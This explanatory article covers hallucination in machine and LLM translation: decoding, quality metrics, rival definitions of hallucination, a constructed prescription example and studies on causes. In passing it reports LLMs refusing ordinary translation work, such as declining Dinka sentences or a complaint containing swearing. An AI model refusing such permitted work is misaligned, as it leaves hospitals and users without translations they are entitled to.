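# Hallucination in LLM Translation and Its Consequences for Healthcare, Legal and Public Services

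## How do machine translation systems produce a sentence?

Machine translation uses software to turn text in one language (the source) into text in another (the target). Sometimes the translation includes content that the source does not support, often in fluent and plausible prose. Researchers call this hallucination. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which the language model GPT-4o translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray."

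Machine translation is now an everyday tool. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, a post by Google vice-president Yao (2026), reports that more than a billion people a month use the company's products for translation help, translating around a trillion words. The service covers almost 250 languages, and the phrase it translates most often is "Thank you." These figures come from a company anniversary post, not an audit, and they aren't broken down by purpose, so they don't show how many of the words come from discharge letters or court summonses.

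### One token at a time

Current systems write a translation one token at a time rather than retrieving a stored one. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings developers adjust during training. The software picks a token, adds it to the output and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end.

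Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, gives the standard formula:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), for t = 1 to m

Here x is the source sentence, y is a complete translation of m tokens, and yₜ is the token at position t. The vertical bar means "given", so the term after the ∏ is the probability of one token given the source and all the tokens before it. The ∏ means that these probabilities are multiplied together.

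Suppose a system is translating the Spanish "Tengo fiebre". It gives "I" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, "have" 0.7 after "I", "a" 0.6 after "I have", and "fever" 0.9 after that. Leaving out the end marker, the probability of "I have a fever" is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.30.

Each token depends on both the source and the tokens before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later token. The probability of a continuation measures how well it fits the patterns of the training text. A continuation that fits well is usually a faithful translation, but not always, and the basic procedure does not check the finished sentence against the source.

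There is some direct evidence that a more probable translation is not always a better one. Picking the most likely token at every step can leave a system with no good way to continue, so translation systems commonly use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at once (typically 4 to 10) and drops the least probable ones as it goes. A wider search finds more probable sentences, but beyond a certain width the translations often get worse. Stap reports this result, usually called the "beam search curse".

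### Dedicated systems and large language models

Two kinds of system now translate text. One is a neural machine translation (NMT) system, a network that developers train specifically to translate. It learns mainly from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, much of which comes from parliamentary proceedings, United Nations documents and multilingual websites. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's M2M-100 models, which learned from 7.5 billion sentence pairs in 100 languages. In the usual design, one part of the network, the encoder, converts the source text into lists of numbers, and another part, the decoder, writes the translation using those numbers at every step. The user chooses a language pair but can give few other instructions.

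A large language model (LLM) is a general text generator. Its developers first train it to continue ordinary text. Most passages are in a single language, and much of the text is English. The training formula is the one above without x, so each token depends only on the tokens before it. To get a translation, the user writes an instruction and pastes in the source, and the model continues the text. The model has no separate encoder for the source, which is part of the preceding text along with the instruction and the model's output so far.

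Stap traces LLMs' translation ability to bilingual text that happens to appear in their training data, such as a web page that prints an English sentence with its German version underneath. Developers can also add such parallel text deliberately. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) cites research in which relatively small amounts were effective and filtering out bad translations mattered most. In Stap's experiments, however, further training on parallel text raised general translation quality but weakened other useful abilities, such as control over how formal the translation is. This damage began with as few as 18,000 examples.

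The LLM's clearest advantage is that it can follow instructions, so a user can ask for plain language or explain who the reader is. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual contest, and Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the 2026 test would supply instructions on how to translate each text.

The same flexibility means that an LLM may return something other than a translation. Bansal and colleagues gave five LLMs a one-line instruction to translate 2,100 pandemic-related sentences in each direction between English and 36 other languages. For 1,300 of the sentences in Dinka, a language of South Sudan, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that it could not provide a translation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned a blank for 1,649 of the sentences it was asked to translate into Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish,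 Gemini and GPT-5.4 both wrote Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script. A refusal or a blank is arguably the best of these failures for a hospital, because staff can notice it without knowing the language.

Whether LLMs or dedicated translation services translate better depends on the language. At WMT in 2025, most of the 36 competing teams used LLMs, usually after extra training for translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) ranked Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro best overall. On the crisis sentences, however, Bansal and colleagues found that Google Translate scored highest for most languages and that LLMs were not competitive for those with little training data. That comparison probably favors the dedicated services somewhat, since the researchers used small, cheap versions of Claude and Gemini and switched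 off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning.

The distinction between the two kinds is also becoming less clear. Google Translate began in 2006 with statistics on how often words and short phrases occur, moved to neural networks in 2016, and now uses Gemini models as well, according to Yao. So studies of Google Translate from 2014 and 2026 examine different systems. Results can also change within a few years. Bansal and colleagues ran the same Somali sentences through Google's service in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Its score for translation into English, on a scale of 0 to 100, went from 57.5 to 37.1 to 59.4, and users would have had no obvious way to notice the changes.

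### Why languages differ

People use more than 7,000 languages. Slightly less than half of humanity has one of 20 languages as a mother tongue, according to estimates used in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). Text is distributed even more unevenly. When a language is used in a parliament, in the press and widely on the web, people produce translations as a by-product of ordinary life. For many other languages, the main parallel text is the Bible, which exists in over 2,000 languages but covers a narrow range of subjects, often in old and formal wording. Commissioning new translations is also difficult, because in many communities older people speak the local language best, while younger people are more at home in English or the official language.

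Researchers call a language with little digital text, and especially little translated text, a low-resource language. Alastruey and colleagues, who built a translation system for 1,600 languages at Meta, sort languages by the number of parallel documents available, most of which are single sentences:

- High-resource: more than 50 million
- Mid-resource: 1 million to 50 million
- Low-resource: 40,000 to 1 million
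- Extremely low-resource: 1,000 to 40,000
- Zero-resource: fewer than 1,000

An older convention uses a single cut-off of one million. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but they reflect real differences in translation quality. Alastruey and colleagues saw a clear shift in quality at about a million documents and another change at about 40,000, roughly a Bible plus one more source. Some languages with almost no parallel text are still translated well, perhaps because they closely resemble a well-resourced neighbour, and a few with plenty are translated badly, perhaps because the text is poor or the script is rare.

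Translating from English into a low-resource language is usually harder than translating from that language into English. To translate a Luganda sentence into English, a network can use similarities with related languages and any words that appeared in its training data, and then write in English, for which it has had an enormous amount of training text. To write Luganda, it has to produce the right words, endings and spellings itself, one token after another, and knowledge from other languages helps much less with that. Alastruey and colleagues call this the "generation bottleneck". When they had existing models translate Bible passages from English into 1,560 languages, the output often did not even remotely resemble the target language, including for languages that the same models could interpret.

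The gap shows in commercial products. For Amharic, the most widely used language of government in Ethiopia, Google Translate scored 61.0 translating into English and 35.8 translating from English in the test by Bansal and colleagues. Scores in different target languages are not strictly comparable, so the exact size of the gap means little, but nearly every language and system showed the same pattern. One exception was Microsoft's service, which scored higher into Lingala than out of it. The pattern is awkward for public services in English-speaking countries, because they mostly translate leaflets, letters and warnings out of English, the weaker direction, into languages they cannot check.

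### How researchers measure quality

The most trusted way to evaluate a translation is to have people judge it. At WMT, professional annotators either mark the faulty passages in a translation and give it an overall score, or classify every error by type and severity. This is slow and expensive, and qualified people are very hard to find for some languages, so most studies rely at least partly on automatic scores.

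BLEU, the oldest score still in wide use, measures overlap with a reference, which is a translation that a human made beforehand. It counts how many of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄))

Each p is the share of runs of that length that match, the formula takes the geometric mean of these shares, and BP is a penalty for output that is too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. By a common rule of thumb, a translation that scores 30 or above is understandable, and one that scores below 10 is almost useless. A related score, chrF++, compares runs of characters as well as words. It works better for languages with many word endings because a nearly correct form still gets partial credit. The Somali and Amharic figures above are chrF++ scores.

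Word overlap is a crude measure of meaning. If the reference translation is "The patient has no fever" and the output is "The patient has a fever", four of the five words match, and so do two of the four pairs of adjacent words. A correct paraphrase can easily score lower.

COMET, the best-known learned score, is a neural network trained to predict how human judges would rate a translation, given the source, the output and a reference. It agrees with human judgement more closely than BLEU does across many language pairs. But it is unreliable in many low-resource languages, and earlier research found that it performs poorly on biomedical text. Bansal and colleagues used BLEU and chrF++ instead for this reason. Automatic scores can also rank systems wrongly. Kocmi and colleagues reported that at WMT in 2025, one entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language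 pair, but human judges placed it considerably below the top systems.

Studies usually report average scores, which can hide a hallucination even if every sentence is scored accurately. If 1,000 sentences each deserve 90 out of 100, replacing one with a complete invention worth 0 lowers the average only to 89.91. No one choosing between two products would notice that difference, even though the invented sentence might state the dose of a medicine.

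Real ratings show the same thing on a larger scale. Bansal and colleagues had four people rate English translations from 1 to 5, where 3 meant usable in a crisis and 1 meant a critical error. Microsoft's translations from Lingala averaged 3.55, well above the usable mark, but about 7% of them, roughly 12 sentences in 168, received a 1. For Eritrean Tigrinya, the average was 3.08 and 11% were critical errors. The samples are small, and a rating of 1 also covers misleading mistranslations and output in the wrong language, so these percentages are not hallucination rates.

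A very low average score is still informative, because a system that constantly invents content will score badly, but a high average is weak evidence that any single sentence is accurate. Google translates a trillion words a month. If a sentence averages 20 words, that is 50 billion sentences, and a failure affecting one in a million would still occur 50,000 times a month.

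## What counts as a hallucination, and what is an ordinary error?

A hallucination rate depends on which bad translations are counted. Researchers have used at least seven definitions of hallucination since 2018, and some contradict each other. For example, output in the wrong language is a leading type of hallucination in one dataset, but researchers removed it from another before counting hallucinations.

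### How the definitions developed

The first definition comes from Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, a paper that later work usually cites as "Lee et al." after its co-author Katherine Lee. They used the word for translations that are "completely untethered from the source material", and they found them by making small changes to the input. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used a version of the test that works like this:

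1. Translate a sentence, and keep it only if the result is at least passable (an adjusted BLEU score above 0.09 against a human reference, on a scale of 0 to 1).
2. Put one common word at the beginning of the source and translate again.
3. Count a hallucination if the new translation has almost nothing in common with the old one (a score below 0.01).

This failure is real, since a stray word in a discharge letter could cause it. But the test only compares two outputs and doesn't check whether their content came from the source, so any kind of collapse counts. When Guerreiro and colleagues ran a similar test on ChatGPT in 2023, the hallucinations included a reply that the sentence was in English and so could not be translated into Vietnamese. The test also misses content invented from a clean sentence, because the first step removes those cases.

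Raunak and colleagues covered that gap with a second category, natural hallucinations, which are severely inadequate translations of unaltered input. They divided these into detached and oscillatory hallucinations. A detached hallucination is fluent but completely inadequate. In their example, a German sentence about needing more rigorous controls was translated as "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by text about the privilege of fighting. An oscillatory hallucination repeats itself. For example, a system translated a sentence about 30 million pizzas into rambling, repetitive text about the United States. They excluded outputs that are too short and outputs that copy the source, both of which the 2018 paper had discussed as hallucinations.

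*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) kept the repetitive type but divided fluent hallucinations into fully detached and strongly detached, because many still have some connection to the source. In one strongly detached example, a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, with only the city carried over from the source.

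They also explicitly excluded missing content and wrong names or dates, even though they call wrong names "rather critical" in a working system. They reason that a wrong date is a failed attempt to translate something in the source text, whereas a hallucination isn't an attempt to translate anything.

There is some evidence that the distinction between hallucinations and ordinary errors is not arbitrary. In one study, professional translators labelled 3,415 suspicious German-to-English translations and found 294 hallucinations and 1,073 other errors. An automatic quality score was good at detecting the other errors but poor at detecting the hallucinations, which suggests that the two behave differently. However, the study covered only one model and one language pair.

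Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, a dataset from Meta covering 18 translation directions, moved from whole sentences to individual words. A translation can then be partly hallucinated, even if only a word or two is unsupported. To separate an invented word from a mistranslated one, their annotators considered three questions:

- Does some source word fall into the same general category of meaning as the suspicious word?
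- Is there a semantic connection between them?
- Can you come up with a reasonable theory of how one led to the other?

If the answer to all three questions is no, the word is a hallucination. Omission has its own label, and annotators set aside any output that was garbled or in another language.

All of these schemes describe dedicated translation systems. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that these schemes no longer suffice, because an LLM translates by following an instruction and can fail to follow it. They therefore define hallucination much more broadly, as any output that "deviates from the explicit and implicit constraints" of the instruction and the source. HalloMTBench, the benchmark they built from LLM output, has two classes of hallucination. Instruction detachment covers text that is left untranslated or is in the wrong language. Source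 detachment covers repetition and extraneous addition, meaning significant content with no basis in the source.

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, approached the problem from inside a translation business, Language Weaver. They prefer the word "overgeneration" for anything extra that an LLM writes, and sort it by amount:

- Oscillatory: words repeated to an extreme, such as one Italian word over and over
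- Detached: all or nearly all of the content is absent from the source
- Partially detached: fluent output with whole chunks that are not in the source
- Minimally detached: a largely correct translation with a couple of extra words that fit well

They added the last category to the older schemes. Their examples include a balcony with a view of the sea, which became a "breathtaking" view in Italian, and a large color screen, which became large and bright.

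*Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026), a study of translation from Sinhala into English, counts as hallucinations much of what Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had excluded. It includes swapped names, altered numbers, antonyms and reversed roles ("The client contacted the manager" for "The manager contacted the client"). It also borrows their label "strongly detached" and applies it to a swapped name, a kind of error they had said was not a hallucination. The two papers' counts of strongly detached output are therefore not comparable.

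### One instruction, six outputs

A constructed example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an American clinic wants to send this instruction to a patient who reads Haitian Creole:

"Take one tablet twice a day after meals. Call your PCP if you get a rash."

PCP stands for primary care physician. Here are six possible outputs, put back into English:

- **Wrong term:** "Take one tablet twice a day before meals. Call your PCP if you get a rash."
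- **Omission:** "Take one tablet twice a day. Call your PCP if you get a rash."
- **Added detail:** "Take one tablet twice a day after meals for seven days. Call your PCP if you get a rash."
- **Detached sentence:** "The market is open on Saturday and the road is good."
- **Wrong language:** an accurate translation, but in French
- **Clarification:** "Take one tablet twice a day after meals. Call your regular doctor if you get a rash."

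The table applies each published definition to each output. The resulting classifications are inferences from the definitions, not the researchers' own verdicts. "Unclear" means the definition doesn't settle the case. The table applies the 2018 test on the assumption that the system translated the instruction properly at first and produced the listed output after somebody added a stray word.

| Scheme | Wrong term | Omission | Added detail | Detached sentence | Wrong language | Clarification |
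|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raunak and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Guerreiro, Voita and Martins | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Dale and colleagues | No | No, separate label | Yes | Yes | Discarded | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vasileva and Sim | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
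| Obeysekara and Jayatilleke | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |

All of the definitions count the sentence about the market as a hallucination, and none of them count the clarification. The invented seven days, probably the most worrying output for a doctor, is not a hallucination under the two oldest schemes, because they were meant to identify translations that are wrong as a whole and this one is mostly right. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins allow for partial detachment, but their examples have lost nearly all of the original meaning, so it is hard to say how their scheme would classify three extra words.

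The two "unclear" entries for Wu and colleagues, under wrong term and omission, have a different cause. Their one-sentence definition covers any departure from the source, which would include "before meals" and the missing "after meals". But neither error fits any type on their list. In practice the list matters more, since annotators assigned each example to one of its types.

### Wrong language, refusals and untranslated text

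These failures arguably count as hallucinations because the user asked for a translation and did not get one. They are also characteristic of LLMs, so a definition that excluded all of them would make LLMs look better than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's hallucinations were mostly text in the wrong language, excess text and failed attempts to translate, while dedicated translation systems more often got stuck repeating characters.

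Vasileva and Sim take this view of refusals and classify them as detached. One model declined to translate a complaint about Microsoft's OneDrive because it contained swearing, and offered to help with a politer version. They give the same label to a reply to the fraction "1/3" that said no translation was needed but then supplied a Japanese version.

Dale and colleagues give two reasons for separating incomprehensible output, including output in the wrong language, from hallucinations. Readers can see that the text is bad, so it doesn't mislead them, and software can detect it without consulting the source, which is impossible with a fluent invention. Both reasons seem right, but the person who notices the problem may not be the one who could fix it. If a clinic needs a leaflet in Haitian Creole and the system produces French, staff who read neither language will print it, and the patient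 will discover that it is no use. Some Haitian patients also read French, so in this case the wrong language might do no harm.

It seems better to count these failures separately, because a combined rate hides how much of the total is fabrication. The mix varies a great deal between models. In HalloMTBench, 69% of GPT-4o mini's hallucinations were output in the wrong language, while 69% of Qwen3-Max's were extraneous additions. A hospital should worry more about Qwen3-Max, even if the two models had the same overall rate.

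### Severe mistranslations

The harder dispute is over whether errors like "before meals" count as hallucinations. Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026), who present more than 350,000 annotated translations in *HAT*, describe hallucinations as output that "may be fluent yet unfaithful to the source content". Read literally, that description also covers serious mistranslations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke explicitly count such errors as hallucinations, and have a practical reason to care about them, because one wrong number or name in a legal or medical text can have important consequences.

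However, they avoided the usual difficulty of telling hallucinations from ordinary errors because they knew where each error came from. They made their training examples by corrupting correct English translations, for instance by changing a number. Someone looking at the output of a real system sees only a wrong word and has to guess its origin.

Dale and colleagues' three questions are a way of making that guess, and the third depends quite heavily on the annotator's imagination. *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia's guidelines for professional translators, includes a sentence about Wikipedia whose translation mentioned Islamic State. The source contained the word "IS", capitalised for emphasis, and the system had apparently taken it for an abbreviation, so Specia calls the error a mistranslation. An annotator who missed the capitals might well have called it a hallucination.

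Low-quality translations are often hard to classify as hallucinations or ordinary errors. When Bansal and colleagues examined the worst translations in their crisis data, from languages such as Dinka and Kanuri, they found some that were irrelevant, some that stayed on topic but had no relation to the source sentence, and some that translated the sentence and then added to it. A few were built around a single key word from the source, and these could be seen as either very bad translations or inventions. Bansal and colleagues did not choose between the two labels for the offensive examples, which they describe as "hallucinations (or severe mistranslations)", and in many cases it is probably right to leave the classification open.

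Keeping severity out of the definition also helps. Specia's guidelines sort critical errors by what they affect, such as safety, names, numbers or negation, and count introduced, deleted and mistranslated content in every category. In one example, "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" became "Shake hands", and in another it lost its first half. Both errors are dangerous, but neither is a fabrication. The "breathtaking" sea view, by contrast, is a fabrication that hardly matters. A count of hallucinations therefore doesn't measure how many errors are dangerous, and evidence that a mistranslation hurt someone is not by itself evidence about hallucination.

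### Faithfulness and truth

Outside translation, people often use "hallucination" for any false statement by an AI system. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the word's meaning shifted and use an example to show the difference between a false statement and one that contradicts its source. A model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked for his address, it replies that he is fictional and has none. This is true of the real world, but it contradicts the passage. Whether it is a hallucination depends on whether the model was supposed to follow the passage or real-world facts.

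They propose a general definition with that choice built in. Let x be the input, y the output and C(y) the set of factual claims in the output. A function T labels each claim true, false or unknown, given a reference world W (whatever the evaluator treats as the truth) and a policy P for handling conflicts between sources of information. Then:

y hallucinates if there is at least one claim c in C(y) for which T(x, c) = false

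The natural standard for judging a translation is its source text, so a faithful translation of a falsehood is not a hallucination. If a leaflet says that antibiotics cure influenza, the translation should say so too, and a court needs a witness's lie translated as the witness told it. Specia's guidelines apply the same principle to a claim that it is safe to walk around Mexico City alone late at night. The advice may be risky, but the translation has no critical error because the risk was already in the source.

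Conversely, an added fact remains unsupported even if it is true. If the tablets in the example were an antibiotic and the doctor did want a seven-day course, "for seven days" would still be a hallucination, correct only by chance, because the duration is not in the source text.

The formula doesn't quite produce this second result on its own. The clinic's instruction neither states nor rules out a seven-day course, so the formula would label that claim "unknown", and only false claims count as hallucinations. One fix is to add a rule that the source is a complete description, as Liu and colleagues do in an example about summarizing a news article. Another is to treat a translation as a claim about what somebody else wrote, because "The clinic told you to take this for seven days" is false.

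*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the source document, from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader couldn't infer from it. By these definitions, "before meals" is intrinsic and "for seven days" is extrinsic. The study found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, but it examined one-sentence summaries by older models, so the figure may not carry over to translation, where the system has less freedom. Wu and colleagues define the terms differently, using "intrinsic" for hallucinations caused by flawed reasoning and "extrinsic" for those caused by missing knowledge.

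### Clarification or fabrication?

Good human translators often add words that have no counterpart in the source, so such words are not always hallucinations. Translators expand abbreviations and spell out what a foreign reader would not know, a practice called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found that LLMs do the same when translating into Italian. "NSW" became New South Wales, "Biden's DOJ" became Biden's Department of Justice, and "A&E", the British name for a hospital emergency department, became *pronto soccorso*, the ordinary Italian term.

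Some additions are unavoidable. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke note that colloquial Sinhala routinely leaves out subjects and pronouns that English grammar requires. A system translating such a sentence has to write "he", "she" or "they" even when the source doesn't specify. The choice may be trivial in a novel but might matter in a statement about who struck whom.

A useful test for telling clarification from fabrication is whether a competent reader of the source, with its context and ordinary background knowledge, would already have understood the added content. Counting words can't distinguish the two. Adding "New South Wales" to an Australian text about planning passes the test, as does translating "PCP" as "regular doctor". Adding "for seven days" to a prescription fails, because a reader couldn't work out from general knowledge how long this patient should take these tablets.

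An example from Vasileva and Sim shows how much the test depends on context. "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner", and they regard "shop" as a correct addition that helps the reader. But if Al's were a bar, "shop" would be an invented detail, and we cannot tell from the sentence alone which it is.

The addition of "on Tmall" in an example from Wu and colleagues is easier to classify. The English source was "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs," and the Chinese output reads, roughly, "So I bought a Sky Q Mini Box on Tmall and put it upstairs." Tmall is a large Chinese shopping site, and Sky Q is a British television service. The source doesn't mention a shop, so a reader could not have inferred Tmall from it. Wu and colleagues call this an extraneous addition, and under Vasileva and Sim's scheme it would be minimally detached.

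Even here, an annotator could probably find an explanation for "Tmall". Its Chinese name, 天猫, literally means "sky cat", so the word "Sky" might conceivably have prompted it. This is speculation, and the output already translates "Sky" correctly by keeping "Sky Q" in English. The explanation would not make the sentence more accurate, but it shows how Dale and colleagues' third question could lead two careful annotators to different answers. The output also turns "got" into "bought", although the box could have been a gift or a free upgrade. Wu and colleagues do not mention this smaller assumption.

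The more difficult case is a Dutch translation that replaced "its" with "North Korea's." The English sentence said that "the acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program" threatens global peace and stability. Vasileva and Sim, who give this example, classify the replacement as minimally detached and warn that it could be politically insensitive in some contexts.

Taken alone, the source sentence does not identify the country, so the name is unsupported, though it is a reasonable guess and may well be correct. If the previous sentence had named North Korea, a human translator might have made the same substitution for clarity, and few editors would object. If the document was about Iran, the translation directs the accusation at the wrong government. If a diplomat had deliberately avoided naming anyone, adding even the right country would be wrong, because it attributes to the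 speaker an accusation they chose not to make. Whether this is a hallucination therefore depends on how much text the evaluator treats as the source. Most of the definitions above leave that open because they apply to one sentence at a time.

Legitimate clarifications may be fairly uncommon. Vasileva and Sim examined 59 Italian translations that one of their detectors had wrongly flagged, and only 3 were clarifications in the strict sense. The share could be higher now, since the translations dated from 2023 and Vasileva and Sim note that only some models are good at clarifying.

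### Why small additions can be worse than gibberish

A reader who receives the same word forty times knows that something has gone wrong, even without knowing what the message was supposed to be. A fluent addition has no such obvious sign of error, and the accurate text around it makes it more credible. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes this point about neural systems in general, whose fluency creates a greater danger of misinforming users than clumsier statistical systems did. The problem has probably become worse with LLMs, since Vasileva and Sim report that the extra content is often much subtler than the "neurobabble" of earlier systems.

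A rarer error can mislead more people if it is harder to notice, so frequency alone is a poor guide. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a clinic sends out 100 garbled instructions and 10 that contain a plausible invented detail. If patients notice 99% of the garbled instructions and 10% of the invented details, they will miss one garbled instruction and nine invented details.

Gibberish can still cause harm, even when it is obvious. A patient with an unreadable leaflet lacks the instructions, and people can't act on an evacuation warning they can't read. Small additions, meanwhile, are not necessarily harmful. Vasileva and Sim's detector missed some one-word and two-word additions, including an Italian "please" at the start of a request about YouTube comments.

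Added words matter if the reader will act on them. A hotel guest can check a description of the view by looking out of the window, but a patient who reads an added "for seven days" has nothing to compare it with. Real prescriptions often specify a number of days, so the patient has no particular reason to ask. If the tablets were for high blood pressure, the patient might stop taking them after a week, believing the doctor had said to.

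## Why do translation models invent content?

Translation models mostly invent content when the source text has too little influence on which words they write. During training, a model learns to use the source, but it also learns which words usually follow one another in the target language. If it gets too little usable information from the source, it writes the words that usually come next, whether or not they match the source.

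Researchers have tested parts of this explanation by changing a model's training or internal activity and counting failures. Other parts, including the common explanation for religious output, are inferred from what the output looks like.

### How a stock phrase wins

Suppose a system trained on German drug leaflets and their English translations is translating a German instruction not to listen to certain people. It has written "Do not" and now has to choose between "drive" and "listen". The numbers below are invented.

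In drug leaflets, "drive" follows "Do not" 50 times as often as "listen" does, so before the source comes into it, the odds favor "drive" by 50 to 1. The source then supplies evidence for "listen". Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(listen | x, h) / p(drive | x, h) = [p(listen | h) / p(drive | h)] × [p(x | listen, h) / p(x | drive, h)]

Here x is the source and h is the text already written. The first ratio on the right measures habit, meaning how much more often one word generally follows "Do not" than the other. The second measures evidence, meaning how much better the source fits one word than the other.

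If the system can read the German well, the evidence from the source might favor "listen" by 1,000 to 1. That outweighs the 50 to 1 odds for "drive", so "listen" wins by 20 to 1 (1,000 ÷ 50). If the German is unfamiliar, the evidence might still favor the right word, but only by 5 to 1, so "drive" wins by 10 to 1 (50 ÷ 5).

By the same arithmetic, unusual statements need stronger evidence than routine ones. Evidence of 5 to 1 would have been enough if the two words had been equally common. This is a problem in medical and legal translation, where unusual details are often the important ones.

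Once the system has written "drive" by mistake, it uses that word to help predict what comes next. In medicine leaflets, "Do not drive" is very often followed by "or use machines", so the system becomes more likely to add that whole phrase, even though it has nothing to do with the source.

A real network outputs only the final probabilities and doesn't calculate the two ratios separately, so researchers have to estimate the source's influence in other ways.

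### Measuring the influence of the source

Most of this evidence is now dated. It comes from dedicated translation systems that researchers studied between 2020 and 2023, many of them small.

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measured how much the source and the tokens already written each contributed to every predicted token. The method worked backwards through the network from the prediction and gave the two contributions shares that always added up to 1. The main model was trained to translate English into French using a million sentence pairs.

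The researchers then replaced the start of the translation with the start of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share dropped sharply at every later position, even when the unrelated text was a single token. Models with more training data, up to 30 million pairs, generally relied on the source more. Both results fit the simple explanation, but the researchers supplied the unrelated words, so the models had not invented them.

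In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) used ALTI+, a method that traces information from each input token through the model's layers to its output. They caused a German-to-English model to hallucinate by adding a placeholder for an unknown word to its unfinished translation. The resulting hallucinations depended little on the source text.

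They also measured a small version of M2M-100, Meta's 100-language system. The source text contributed much less when the system translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. They hypothesize that the Zulu already in the translation is unfamiliar enough to disrupt the model as the placeholder did, and they call for further research.

Guerreiro and colleagues found that the M2M-100 models hallucinated more when translating out of English than into it. The smallest model's hallucination rate averaged 6.2% out of English and 1.8% into it. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn, as background to their Sinhala study, that a model with a strong command of English can write plausible English unrelated to the source. If such strong habits were the whole problem, translation into English should produce the most hallucinations. Since it didn't in the M2M-100 models, weak evidence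 from the source may matter more.

Guerreiro and colleagues also found that the M2M-100 models tended to rely less on the source in low-resource languages, where detached hallucinations were more common. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used low ALTI+ scores to find the detached hallucinations, which partly built low source contribution into the definition.

Their comparison with SMaLL-100, a compact model trained to imitate the largest M2M-100 model, is more informative. SMaLL-100 relied on the source more consistently and hallucinated far less in low-resource languages. One possible reason is that its decoder has 3 layers instead of 12, so it may depend more on the encoder's representation of the source. But SMaLL-100's developers also balanced its training data across languages, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

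The main evidence against the simple explanation comes from Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They added misspellings, stray capitals or an extra word to English source sentences, then applied the credit-sharing method of Voita and colleagues to 2,200 hallucinations that a model had produced by itself when translating them into Chinese. In one case, a few typos turned a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad into a notice that administrators may keep or delete comments, which reads like website boilerplate.

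In these hallucinations, the source's total share of influence was slightly higher than in the normal translations, by about 0.1. But that influence came from a small number of source words, especially near the beginning of the sentence, and it stayed on the same words throughout. In a normal translation, the influential words change as the output progresses. Both patterns carried over to hallucinations on unaltered text well enough to be useful for detection.

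A "weak source signal" therefore probably means little usable information, not little total influence. A network that draws on the same two words for a whole sentence can weight them heavily and still get almost no information about what to write next. This reading is consistent with the toy odds, but it doesn't fully reconcile the studies, which used different measures and provoked hallucinations in different ways.

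### Exposure bias and unfamiliar subjects

In standard training, a translation model predicts each token of a human translation from the source text and the human's earlier tokens. In use, it predicts each token from the source text and its own earlier tokens, some of which are wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Because the model was trained only with correct earlier tokens, it may rely on them too heavily and recover poorly from its own errors.

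Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by changing the training method. They trained German-to-English models on medical text, then tested them on medical text and on four unfamiliar domains: IT, law, subtitles and the Koran. German speakers judged the output and counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

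With standard training, 1–2% of the medical translations were hallucinations, against 33–35% of the others. The researchers then gave the models additional training with a method called minimum risk training, in which a model practises on translations that it has written itself. The method minimizes this quantity:

Risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Here ỹ is one of the model's own four attempts at translating each sentence, y is the human translation, and Δ is a penalty that grows as the attempt's BLEU score falls. Training makes heavily penalized attempts less probable. On the unfamiliar text, hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another.

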